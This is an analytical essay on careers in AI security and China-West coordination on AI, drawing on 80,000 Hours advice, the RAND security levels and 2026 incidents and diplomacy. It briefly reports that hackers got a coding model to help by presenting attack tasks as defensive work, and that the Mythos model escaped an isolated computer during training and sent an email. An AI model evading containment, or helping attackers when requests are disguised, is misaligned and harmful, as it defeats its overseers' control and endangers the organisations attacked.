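The most concrete evidence in the 2019 post was Open Philanthropy's attempt to hire a full-time security expert to help the organisations it funded. It began looking in February 2018 and still hadn't found anyone sixteen months later. The expert was meant to work out which protective measures were feasible and how much they would deter attackers, help grantees implement them, and build a field of specialists concerned with catastrophic risks.

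Senior security professionals repeatedly told Open Philanthropy that it was a seller's market. The candidates it wanted could earn six or seven figures a year elsewhere. Open Philanthropy also knew too little about security to judge applicants well, which was a problem because whoever it hired would learn where its grantees were vulnerable. Grantees might also feel unable to turn away an expert sent by their funder, even if they had doubts about the person.

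Karnofsky later called it the worst hiring experience he had ever seen. He once asked a security professional to look out for candidates, and the person laughed, because everyone asked for that and all the good people already had well-paid, exciting jobs.

Some of the difficulty came from Open Philanthropy's position rather than from a shortage of security specialists. An AI company can offer a large team, interesting technical problems and very high pay, and it usually has security staff who can interview candidates. The failed search is good evidence that small nonprofits struggled to hire these people in 2018, but weak evidence about OpenAI or Google. Outsiders can also miss things that put specialists off. The form that 80,000 Hours set up in 2019 to find security people required a Google account, and one commenter pointed out that this might well deter anyone who cared about privacy.

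### How secure the companies are

The usual scale for measuring an AI company's security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, 2024), a report by RAND, a research institute with long ties to the US government's national security work. The report lists the ways someone might steal a model and judges which attackers could manage each. There are 38 ways, according to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report then defines five security levels (SLs), each named for the most capable attack that a company at that level could probably defeat.

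| Level | Attack it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers taking opportunities | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals for several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking agencies | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
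| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

The scale roughly indicates how serious a threat is meant by the otherwise vague term "state attacker". A foreign agency may treat an AI company as one target among hundreds or as its most important one, and a company at SL4 is safe only in the first case. Even SL5, the top level, does not guarantee protection in the second. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a first attempt to turn that level into requirements for data centres, describes it as security that "could plausibly thwart" such top-priority operations.

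The leading companies are some way below this. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That's a fair reason to doubt the exact rating. But a company has little reason to admit to weaknesses it doesn't have, and Anthropic's own risk report from August had already said that its current protections weren't meant to cover sophisticated insiders, or state attackers using chains of previously unknown software flaws. The report also said that no frontier developer met the standard of protecting against them.

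Several incidents in 2026 suggest that attackers don't always need state backing. In September a small Indian firm called Hacktron broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). The intrusion was part of a programme for finding bugs, but a hostile one might have started in the same way. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an incident at Anthropic that spring, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. But the route had been open for several weeks, and the company learned of it from an outside tip.

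Buildings may be harder to fix than software. According to a 2025 report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, even the most advanced data centres then under construction were probably vulnerable to theft and sabotage. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the report, warned that owners might be unable to retrofit dozens of sites to the necessary standard. Karnofsky similarly says that organisations can't quickly add security by hiring a great team. If they're right, specialists are most useful years before a company has a model worth stealing through a major intelligence operation.

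All this supports the claim that the problem is serious and unsolved, but it's less clear that a lack of specialists is the reason. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the companies' spending on security doesn't match what they say about the risks, and that governments should require them to do more. If a company has chosen not to buy better security, training more specialists won't make it much safer.

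### How much a thief would gain

Bruce Schneier, probably the best-known writer on computer security, was doubtful about the special case for AI when 80,000 Hours interviewed him a few months after the 2019 argument came out (Wiblin and Harris, 2019, *Bruce Schneier on how insecure electronic voting could break the United States*). He thought security was an excellent way to improve the world, because everything else that computers do depends on it, but he wasn't very worried about AI. He said people were already stealing models and tricking machine-learning systems, and whatever solved those problems would carry over to more powerful systems. He advised people to find an organisation they believed in and help it, without trying to work out which was best.

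Schneier may well have been right that the techniques carry over, but some employers are still better choices than others. If a model stolen from one company could harm millions of people, it matters a lot whether a good engineer works there or at a shop. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, suggested that the stakes would keep rising as people used AI for more things. Schneier conceded that a difference in degree eventually becomes a difference in kind, though he didn't know when that would happen.

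A different remark of his is harder to answer. He said that secrets in AI don't last, that today's state of the art would be ordinary in six months, and that security would come from moving fast. In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put the American lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). If so, a Chinese developer that stole the best American model would gain at most nine months from a single theft. (It would gain more by stealing each new model as it appeared, since it would then never fall behind.)

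Openly released models weaken the case further, since there is no need to steal a model that anyone can download. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, and researchers say this is narrowing the gap with the United States, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). A terrorist group could wait for an open model to become good enough, and security at Anthropic would not prevent that.

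Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train its own. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA have accused China-based companies of doing this to American models, according to Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. Securing the weights doesn't prevent distillation, so this kind of security work mostly involves spotting suspicious customers.

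So the value of preventing theft depends mainly on what can happen in a few months. According to *AI security* by 80,000 Hours, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it was holding back its Mythos model because of the model's skill at finding security flaws, and gave a small number of partners access so that they could repair critical software first. A public version followed eight weeks later. Anyone who had stolen the weights at the start would have had the same tool, with no restrictions, while many of the flaws were still there. The eight weeks mattered because defenders had urgent repairs to make. If a model only writes better marketing copy, a few months' delay would hardly matter to anyone except the company.

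Wiblin suggested to Karnofsky that companies may be unable to keep out a determined state, since even the greatest security effort in history might only raise the price of a theft to $1 billion, which is very little to China. Karnofsky replied that people often fail at things that are really hard. The thieves might botch several attempts, or take so long that the company had a better model by the time they succeeded. They might also get caught, and if governments had agreed on rules for AI by then, the penalty could be severe.

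This seems right, since imperfect security can still be worth having. Schneier also thought raising an attacker's costs was worthwhile, even though attack is easier than defence. His example was Google, which Chinese hackers and the NSA had both penetrated. He believed the company had since become secure against most state attacks, though he said he didn't know the details.

### Whether others would do it anyway

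An early worry was that there would be too few important security jobs, which even Zabel and Muehlhauser expected to be rarer than jobs in AI policy. The growth of the AI companies has mostly removed that worry, but it has made it more pressing to ask why such rich companies would need altruists to protect their most valuable property.

AI companies underinvest in security partly because they bear only part of the loss from a theft. To use invented numbers, suppose a theft would cost a company $5 billion in lost business and cause $50 billion of expected harm to everyone else. A measure that costs $200 million and makes theft two percentage points less likely is worth only $100 million to the company, so the company won't spend the money. The same measure is worth $1.1 billion to the world as a whole. A gap like this exists whenever most victims of misuse are not the company's shareholders.

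Jarrah Bloomfield, who wrote the 2023 career review, gives a good example in its comments. Bloomfield had talked to the head of security at a large technology company about the damage that a leak from an AI start-up could do to the world. The expert suggested, among other things, that AI companies buy cyber insurance. Bloomfield pointed out that insurance wouldn't stop a foreign state from using a stolen language model on its own citizens. The expert first replied that nobody could sue the company over that, but then agreed. Bloomfield thought the expert was just unused to considering harms beyond those to the company's success and survival, rather than callous.

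Bloomfield also described an organisation with altruistic goals that hired contractors to reduce the risk of a damaging break-in. Although the organisation had explained that sales weren't the point, the contractors wrote the kind of policies firms use to reassure business customers, including a line telling staff not to be the reason the company lost a sale.

One commenter drew the opposite conclusion from these stories, arguing that if ordinary experts have the skills and only miss the point, a few consultants could explain it to them and the movement would need very few specialists of its own. Others replied that an outside consultant isn't responsible when things go wrong and that somebody inside the organisation should be. It may be best to combine the two. A small organisation needs one person who understands both the mission and the threats, and that person can then buy in technical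 work. Bloomfield agreed that such people tend to be senior and that the industry doesn't have enough of them.

The gap between private and public losses gives the large AI companies a reason to create too few security posts, or to give the people in them too little authority. Recruiting more applicants doesn't change that incentive. Someone who wants to change it may do more good in government, writing the security rules that Neuberger wants, than as one more engineer at a company that has already decided how much to spend on security.

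### Whether better security could do harm

Bloomfield's review suggests that security is a relatively safe choice for people who worry about accidentally making things worse. When hackers break into a company, much of the harm often falls on people who trusted it with their data, so preventing the attack is good even if the company does nothing useful. This reasoning applies better to a hospital or a bank than to a company building a technology that might be catastrophic even if nobody steals it.

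Strong security could entrench a few companies. Karnofsky has suggested that governments should require minimum security for any licence to train frontier models, and has said they should arguably treat all AI models as top-secret. OpenAI could afford that, but a university or a start-up might not be able to. Karnofsky also wants people with good values to control the most powerful systems, which assumes that the companies now in the lead have good values, or at least better ones than the likely thieves. 80,000 Hours accepts in *AI security* that whoever controls a secure and well-behaved AI system could use it to seize power.

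But when a state steals an AI system, only one more powerful organisation gains it, and that organisation will probably keep it secret too. People who worry about concentrated power therefore have a much better reason to favour open release or public oversight than to tolerate weak security. A licensing rule could also apply only to developers that already spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model.

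Better security might also speed up AI development. A company that believes it can't protect a dangerous model may hesitate to train one, and a good security team removes that reason to hesitate. Investors will also pay more for a lead that lasts. But under serious protection, researchers lose access to things they want, and the isolated networks that governments use for secrets slow everything down. It's hard to say which effect is larger, and it probably varies by company. Zabel and Muehlhauser hoped that better security would allow more time for safety checks, but that depends on managers using the time that way. Anyone considering one of these jobs should find out whether the company has ever delayed a release for safety reasons.

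### How the advice changed

The recommendation has had three main versions, and they describe rather different careers.

| | 2019 post | January 2023 review | 2026 rewrite |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main readers | Technically trained people worried about catastrophic risks | Students and IT workers who want to do good | Security professionals |
| What they would protect | AI projects, biological research, a funder and its grantees | Any organisation working on a pressing problem | AI systems and the hardware they run on |
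| Suggested start | A top security team in industry, perhaps an intelligence agency | A degree or an IT support job, then a defensive role | Apply for jobs now |
| Main warning | There may be no relevant job within a couple of years | Some employers only want to look secure | The work can date quickly, often with little supervision |

Zabel and Muehlhauser hadn't studied the best ways to enter the field, expected the training to be very hard, and were "especially wary" of making strong recommendations. They suggested this path only to people who could accept not finding a directly relevant job for some time.

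Bloomfield's review is broader and more practical. It opens with the hacking of John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. An aide called a forged warning about Podesta's password "legitimate", which he later said was a typo, and Russian intelligence got into the account. Most of the review is about ordinary mistakes like this at important organisations. It treats security as a support function, like operations, whose value depends on what the employer does. It discusses AI companies alongside laboratories that handle dangerous genetic sequences, grantmakers and governments. Readers could start on a help desk without a degree, and the review advises spending the first few years wherever they would learn fastest.

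The 2026 rewrite drops most of this. 80,000 Hours now presents security failures as the source of many of the worst outcomes from AI, rather than as something that interferes with other people's good work. The guide adds verification, the technical work of checking that companies and governments follow rules about AI. It also covers containing AI systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend. It no longer discusses biological laboratories, though their notes are presumably still as dangerous as in 2023.

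Some of the new advice reflects the change in readership. Since experienced people can learn the AI side on the job, 80,000 Hours tells them to start applying straight away. It particularly wants people who can manage others and specialists in cryptography and the methods of foreign intelligence agencies. In a short section for beginners, it mainly recommends fellowships and university groups.

The 2023 advice was reasonable when it was given. A reader who took an IT support job in early 2023 and then moved into a security team would have had about three years' experience by mid-2026, and would be roughly the kind of person the new guide is aimed at. The advice changed partly because there was less time left to train people. But if AI progress is slower than 80,000 Hours expects, it will also want experienced people in 2030, and it now does less to help people gain that experience.

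### When AI finds the flaws

AI systems can now do much of what security specialists do, as Schneier expected in 2019. He thought that finding software flaws was well suited to automation and that this would eventually favour defenders, because a developer who finds a flaw first can remove it permanently, while an attacker can use it only until someone notices. Once the tools were built into the software used to write programs, he thought flaws might disappear, perhaps within 5, 10 or 20 years. Before that, he expected a very bad period in which attackers could search everything already in use for flaws. Cheap connected devices that nobody can update would stay vulnerable for decades.

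The bad period seems to have begun. In 2025 a group that Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored used the company's coding tool against about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Just Security, a law and policy site, explains that the hackers split the job into small tasks and presented them to the tool as defensive work. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* concludes that the danger goes beyond newly discovered flaws, because AI helps attackers at every stage of an operation and lets them work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources.

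Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI fits that description, since CBS News reports that three people carried it out using a rival company's model. Models can also get past some defences themselves. According to 80,000 Hours, Mythos escaped from an isolated computer during its training, got online and sent an email.

RAND's scale, which rates an attack by the people and money behind it, may soon be outdated if a few people with a good model can do what once took a large team. Most attackers have to use public models, whose safeguards hinder them, but someone who has stolen the weights can avoid those safeguards. The argument for preventing theft is stronger than it was in 2019, when a stolen model could write passable paragraphs, because a thief could now use one stolen model to help steal the next.

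Specialists whose main skill is finding bugs have the most to fear from AI, since a model can search far more code for much less money. But somebody still has to decide which repairs are urgent and make sure that a hasty one doesn't break something else. The Financial Times' *Anthropic's Mythos AI model tests limits of global cyber defences* reports internal concerns that companies would use Mythos to find more flaws than they could deal with in the near future. AI can help with repairs too, but so far the surge in discovered flaws has probably created more work than AI has removed.

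Other employers will also want security staff. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that everyone who runs business software needs to strengthen their defences, ideally within a few months. If banks and power companies all try to do this at once, AI developers and small nonprofits will find it even harder to hire experienced staff. Someone who joins them out of concern about catastrophe is then more likely to fill a post that would otherwise have stayed empty.

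AI is less help with the parts of the job that involve people and buildings. An employee with legitimate access can copy a file without exploiting any software flaw, and a foreign agency that can't find a flaw may try to bribe or threaten such an employee. Someone has to decide who gets access, check the contractors, inspect the data centre and persuade busy researchers to accept inconvenient security measures. If software eventually becomes as safe as Schneier hopes, thieves will rely more on insiders and physical access. It is probably safest for a new specialist to learn all the ways an organisation's model weights could be stolen, and to leave much of the search for software flaws to machines.

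## China expertise: coordination between China and the West on AI

80,000 Hours recommended expertise on China because it thought that China and the West would have to cooperate on the largest risks, and that very few people could help them do it. People who protect AI models, by contrast, have to think of China mainly as a possible thief.

### The 2018 argument

*Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, a February 2018 guide for 80,000 Hours by Benjamin Todd and Brian Tse, made the case for this coordination by first pointing out that China mattered to almost every problem the charity cared about. (Tse later founded Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.) China had nearly a fifth of the world's people, which made it central to stopping pandemics. It was a nuclear power and North Korea's largest trading partner, produced about 30% of the world's carbon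 dioxide emissions, and had recently become the largest consumer of factory-farmed meat. Its government had also announced a plan to lead the world in AI. Todd and Tse thought China was probably the most important country for AI after the United States and the United Kingdom, and the UK was a contender only because DeepMind was based in London.

Few Westerners knew much about China. Todd had studied history at school for 13 years without a module on it. In 2013 American colleges had about 198,000 students of French and 61,000 of Chinese. Todd and Tse also considered Russia and India but listed neither as a priority. Russia had a smaller economy and a weaker technology industry than China. India seemed less likely to lead in new technologies, and its many English speakers already filled some of the gap in knowledge.

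The last part of the argument was that organisations in effective altruism struggled to find staff who knew both China and effective altruism, or who had contacts among Chinese experts. These organisations wanted to understand China, and some had begun funding projects or attending conferences there.

Effective altruist organisations could have hired one of the many scholars who study China for a living, but Todd and Tse saw two problems. They thought that people in foreign policy usually reason from the national interest, and that few both try to help everyone equally and are careful about how confident to be. They also thought the organisations would find it hard to use the assessments of someone who didn't talk the way effective altruists do. The second problem is partly the organisations' fault. A China scholar could learn to talk that way in a few months, whereas Todd and Tse expected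 an effective altruist to need 6 to 18 months of full-time study to hold a conversation in Chinese and several years to handle business documents.

They recommended the path mainly to people with an interest in China and a talent for research in the humanities, which made it one of the few priority paths for someone who had studied history or languages. Readers with strong quantitative skills would probably do better to work on AI directly.

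### Why they advised against outreach

Todd and Tse thought broad outreach in China would probably do harm, but they knew some readers would take what they wrote as a suggestion to win converts there.

They worried most about "lock-in", meaning that a message is very hard to withdraw once it has spread. 80,000 Hours knew this from its own mistakes. It promoted earning to give in its early days, and years later many people still thought that was its main advice, however often it said otherwise. A mistake in China could do more harm. The government censors what people publish and distrusts independent groups that seek change from below, and an organisation it blacklists may never get back in.

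The first attempts at translation had gone badly. The Chinese phrase for "effective altruism" used a word for altruism that implied great self-sacrifice, and the phrase sounded foreign and rather like a political ideology. One translation of "existential risk" was very close to the name of a computer game. The content of the English materials also suited Chinese readers poorly, because much of it urged people to give to charities in Africa, and international giving was much rarer in China. Todd and Tse thought a Chinese writer might do better to quote Mozi, who argued for universal concern around 400 BCE, than the philosopher Peter Singer.

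They wanted a few strong relationships with Chinese experts instead. This was sensible, because a private conversation that goes wrong does much less damage than a bad public campaign. But the path therefore depends heavily on personal trust, which takes years to build and which a newcomer can't easily inherit from a predecessor.

### From China in general to AI

In its 2022 review, 80,000 Hours narrowed the China expertise path to focus on AI safety and governance, because it believed that AI mattered most for the long-run future and that relations over AI could be among the most important parts of the US-China relationship.

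Todd and Tse could not name any organisation focused on China's role in engineered pandemics, and the later review, with its narrower scope, does not fill that gap. In AI, by contrast, prospects for a specialist have improved. The 2018 guide identified no Chinese organisation explicitly working on long-term AI safety, while the current review by 80,000 Hours names more than a dozen companies, university groups and institutes where someone might do such work.

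The review's main argument is that AI safety is a global public good. If one country makes AI less likely to cause a catastrophe, everyone benefits, but that country bears the cost. To use invented numbers, suppose delaying a risky model costs a country $10 billion and spares it and its rival $7.5 billion each in expected harm.

| | China delays | China doesn't delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The US delays | Each gains $5 billion | The US loses $2.5 billion, China gains $7.5 billion |
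| The US doesn't delay | The US gains $7.5 billion, China loses $2.5 billion | Neither gains anything |

Each country is $2.5 billion better off if it doesn't delay, whatever the other does. So neither delays, although both would prefer the outcome where both do (the top left corner). This is a prisoner's dilemma. A race makes it worse, because a country that delays alone also falls behind. If falling behind costs another $5 billion, the country that delays alone loses $7.5 billion.

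Governments usually solve coordination problems through an agreement, and each has to believe that the other will keep it. Someone who understands both countries can help build that trust by explaining what a Chinese regulator means by a proposal or how Beijing will interpret a speech in Washington. 80,000 Hours cites the protection of the ozone layer as proof that countries can provide a global public good.

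The argument is weaker if a government expects to suffer most of the harm itself. If delay spared the United States $12 billion rather than $7.5 billion, it would benefit from delaying regardless of what China did. A government convinced that a model might kill its own citizens wouldn't need a treaty before stopping it. Persuading each government separately may therefore achieve part of what coordination is meant to.

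80,000 Hours gives two reasons to expect that cooperation won't happen by itself. The two governments disagree about values and legitimate uses of technology, and some scholars think conflict becomes likely when a rising power catches up with a dominant one. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that scholars dispute whether this theory is sound and whether it fits China. It also argues that Chinese interest in AI safety is growing, that very few people work on coordination full-time, and that expertise on China would remain useful even if the AI work failed.

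### The jobs

The review describes about nine kinds of work, some in China and some elsewhere.

| Work | Possible employers | What a candidate needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technical safety research in China | DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen team, laboratories at Peking and Tsinghua universities | A strong research record, and usually good Chinese |
| Governance research in China | Government-linked institutes, Tsinghua and Fudan universities | Often Chinese citizenship and a degree from a leading Chinese university |
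| Policy or compliance at a Chinese company | Tencent's and Alibaba's research institutes, DeepSeek's legal staff | Policy or legal skills and some technical knowledge |
| Policy at a Western AI company | OpenAI, DeepMind | The initiative to create a China role, since companies rarely advertise one |
| Analysis of Chinese AI | Think tanks such as Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment | Mandarin, a relevant degree and occasionally a security clearance |
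| Long-term research, including on cooperation | Research groups such as the Centre for the Governance of AI | The ability to run a project with little direction |
| Translation | Newsletters, university projects, publishers | Excellent Chinese and English, and tolerance for contract work |

Translation matters because Western AI news reaches Chinese readers quickly, while much less Chinese AI news reaches Western readers. Jeff Ding, who has made this point, runs the newsletter ChinAI to correct the imbalance. In ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, he translated a research report by CAICT, an institute under China's industry ministry, when CAICT was inviting companies to register for a new round of assessments. Without such translations, an American official who doesn't read Chinese could easily miss that these assessments exist.

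80,000 Hours hasn't investigated China-focused jobs inside the American, British or Chinese governments, although governments make the agreements that, according to the argument, are needed. Its review covers only people who advise, study or translate for the decision-makers.

### Four things that have to go right

80,000 Hours expects the median person on this path to have little impact, because it considers it somewhat unlikely that all the conditions for an outsized impact will hold. The person must be in the right place when the important decisions come, and must have the judgement and expertise to improve them. AI must turn out to matter as much as it now seems to. Coordination must be possible, but must not be something that would have happened anyway.

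It gives no probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that each condition has a 40% chance of holding and that they are independent. Then

$$0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.0256$$

or about 2.6%. The career would beat a safe alternative only if success did at least 39 times as much good as the alternative. This is very sensitive to the guesses, since raising each chance to 50% would more than double the result, to 6.25%.

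The conditions probably aren't independent, though. Someone with good judgement is more likely to get an influential post. A frightening AI incident could reveal the stakes, create jobs for specialists and push governments to negotiate. But high stakes can also make agreement harder, because each country has more to gain by staying ahead.

| Assumption (each condition still has a 40% chance overall) | Chance that all four hold |
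| --- | --- |
| High stakes halve the chance that coordination is possible | 1.3% |
| All four are independent | 2.6% |
| People who reach the right place have a 70% chance of good judgement | 4.5% |
| Half of possible futures give each condition a 70% chance, the other half 10% | 12% |
| The four always hold or fail together | 40% |

In every row, the median person achieves little. The same would be true of any career with four independent requirements, unless each had at least an 84% chance of being met, so this doesn't count against the China path in particular. Most attempts to influence a government are probably similar.

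The number of people on the path also matters, because the stakes and the possibility of agreement are the same for all of them, whatever any one person does. If each condition has an independent 40% chance, both of these are favourable 16% of the time, and each person then has a 16% chance of being well placed and wise. If one such person is enough, a single recruit succeeds 2.6% of the time and ten recruits produce at least one success 13% of the time. Even a hundred recruits can't raise that above 16%. The first few specialists are therefore worth far more than the rest, unless the work needs a whole team.

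The calculation is too harsh because it treats success as all or nothing. A translator who helps American analysts avoid one serious misreading has done something useful even if no treaty follows. 80,000 Hours still recommends the path because success could matter enormously and the skills are useful elsewhere. That argument is fair, but the path suits someone who can accept that they will probably never see a result.

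### Whether the governments can agree

One of the conditions 80,000 Hours listed was that coordination be solvable, which critics could fairly doubt. According to Concordia AI, the Chinese and American governments held one official dialogue on AI in May 2024 and agreed later that year that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, but then held no formal talks about AI risks for two years. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that Xi Jinping told Donald Trump at a meeting in 2025 that cooperation on AI had good prospects, and that the American side didn't acknowledge discussing it.

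The leaders restarted the talks at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Semafor reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to discuss how to keep AI models away from non-state groups. Reactions didn't follow party lines. Some people who favoured a channel were still wary of trusting China, and others thought a dialogue could backfire.

US and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in New York on 20 September, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that it took place under the two countries' mechanism for trade consultations. A few days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) gives the Chinese announcement.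 *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", its preferred term.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups might stop disputes from escalating. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and argued that the two governments needed to get into the habit of talking before a crisis came.

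Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Beforehand, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards, he announced that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same interview, he called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). At the summit, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

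So coordination is possible, at least where neither side has to give up much. A telephone line and an exchange of testing methods don't require anyone to delay a model, which was the difficult choice in the prisoner's dilemma. Negotiators will find it harder to go further. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* criticises a proposal by Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, that the talks should aim for some constraints on Chinese AI development and only modest ones on American capabilities. Beijing has little reason to accept such terms. But *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues that practical cooperation can go on alongside competition. Xiao is deputy director of a Tsinghua University centre that 80,000 Hours lists as a possible employer.

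The talks also show how hard it is for specialists to predict where in government they will be most useful. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side in the earlier talks and treated them as a matter of national security and technology governance. China saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship. In 2026 the new dialogue began inside trade negotiations, with the Treasury Secretary as its public face. A specialist who had spent years preparing for a post at the State Department may have found that much of the work had moved to another department.

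Heads of government can decide to create an incident channel without help from a longtermist China expert, but someone then has to work out which incidents count, who answers the call, and how much either side can reveal without exposing its weaknesses. Answering those questions requires people who know AI, speak both languages and understand how the other side's bureaucracy works. The agreements of 2026 have probably made such people more useful than they were during the two-year freeze.

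### How seriously China takes AI safety

The evidence that Chinese interest in AI safety was growing used to be thin. An earlier version of the review by 80,000 Hours cited an early 2020 survey of only 49 Chinese AI researchers, of whom 71% thought concern about AI safety in China was moderate and 6% thought it was significant.

Much more information is now available about China's work on AI safety. By spring 2024, Chinese researchers were publishing nearly 15 technical papers a month on the safety of frontier AI, and 11 groups produced a large share of them, according to *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). A national framework for AI governance in 2025 acknowledged that humans might lose control of AI and that it could help people misuse chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The same year, leading Chinese scientists attended an international dialogue in Shanghai, where participants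 agreed that some AI systems could already undermine their creators' control. At the World AI Conference, which Premier Li Qiang opened, China proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI, although Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes the details and timetable as vague.

In July 2026 Xi attended the conference for the first time. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* also records a safety forum there with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the launch of the second version of a platform that monitors frontier model risks. Experts also cooperate outside China. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), alongside researchers from Britain and the United States.

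It's less clear that Chinese officials worry about the same things as longtermists. A major state-affiliated think tank accepted in a report that very advanced AI might escape human control, but gave this a medium-to-low priority because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term. It also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks (both in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*). A Chinese standards report on AI agents mostly covers data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems, and includes some measures for human intervention (Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*).

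The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, which is why Ding's translation of the CAICT report has "Safety/Security" in its title. A Chinese and an American official could therefore agree that AI safety is important while one is thinking of social stability and the other of a system that deceives its operators. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue on catastrophic risks but argues that the Communist Party's political goals tightly constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that parts of the state's idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

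This is a good reason to want people who can tell the two meanings apart. It also limits what friendly contacts can achieve, since a Chinese scientist who shares a Western colleague's fears may have no power to act on them. Much of the English-language evidence comes from Concordia AI, whose founder helped write the original career advice and whose purpose is to promote AI safety and cooperation. It does report findings that don't help its cause, including the think tank's low ranking of loss of control, but readers who don't know Chinese have few ways to check what it leaves out.

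For someone choosing a career, growing interest makes progress more likely, but it also makes Chinese institutions more likely to do the work themselves. A foreigner who could explain AI alignment in Beijing offered something rare in 2018, but would now be competing with researchers at Peking University who publish on it.

### Working for a Chinese developer

A safety researcher at a Chinese AI company might make its models less dangerous, but might also make them more capable and speed up whatever the company builds next. 80,000 Hours used to recommend these jobs with few specific warnings. It now says they carry "a substantial risk of harm", because an employee could speed up AI development and worsen the AI race.

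80,000 Hours advises researchers to join a team whose leaders already care about the risks, since it is hard to change leaders' minds from a junior position, and to ask current employees how well the company keeps its public promises. It says much of its guidance on American AI companies also applies to Chinese ones.

The type of work probably matters more than the company's nationality. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, while testing whether it will help someone attack a power grid does much less for sales. Safety training offers little protection once a company releases a model's weights openly, as many Chinese companies do, so the most useful safety work at those companies may be tests that could stop or delay a release.

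University laboratories have ties to industry, so they may be a less cautious choice than they look. Researchers at Peking University, for example, have worked on alignment with Alibaba. The US government has placed trade restrictions on Huawei, SenseTime, Z.ai and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and 80,000 Hours warns that working at one of them could make it harder to get an American security clearance or collaborate with American partners later.

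### Clearances and nationality

Todd and Tse thought a China specialist should probably live in the country for at least a year. But living there can disqualify the specialist from government work at home. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has suggested that long stays in China, or close and continuing contact with Chinese nationals, could make it harder for an American to get a security clearance. 80,000 Hours has heard that even a visit might rule someone out of certain Western government jobs.

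People who have spent time in China may still be able to work in US government or policy. The Boren Awards, a US programme for people who want to work in the federal government, include China among their preferred countries for study. Matthew Pottinger reported from Beijing as a journalist and later became US deputy national security adviser. 80,000 Hours expects that only a small fraction of jobs at the think tanks it names require a security clearance. It also expects people who worked for foreign media in China to have less trouble getting one than people who worked for bodies linked to the Chinese government.

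Still, someone who wants to work on secret material should ask people in the relevant agency before moving to Beijing, and might do better to learn Mandarin in Taiwan. The order of these steps matters much less for someone who wants to research or translate public documents.

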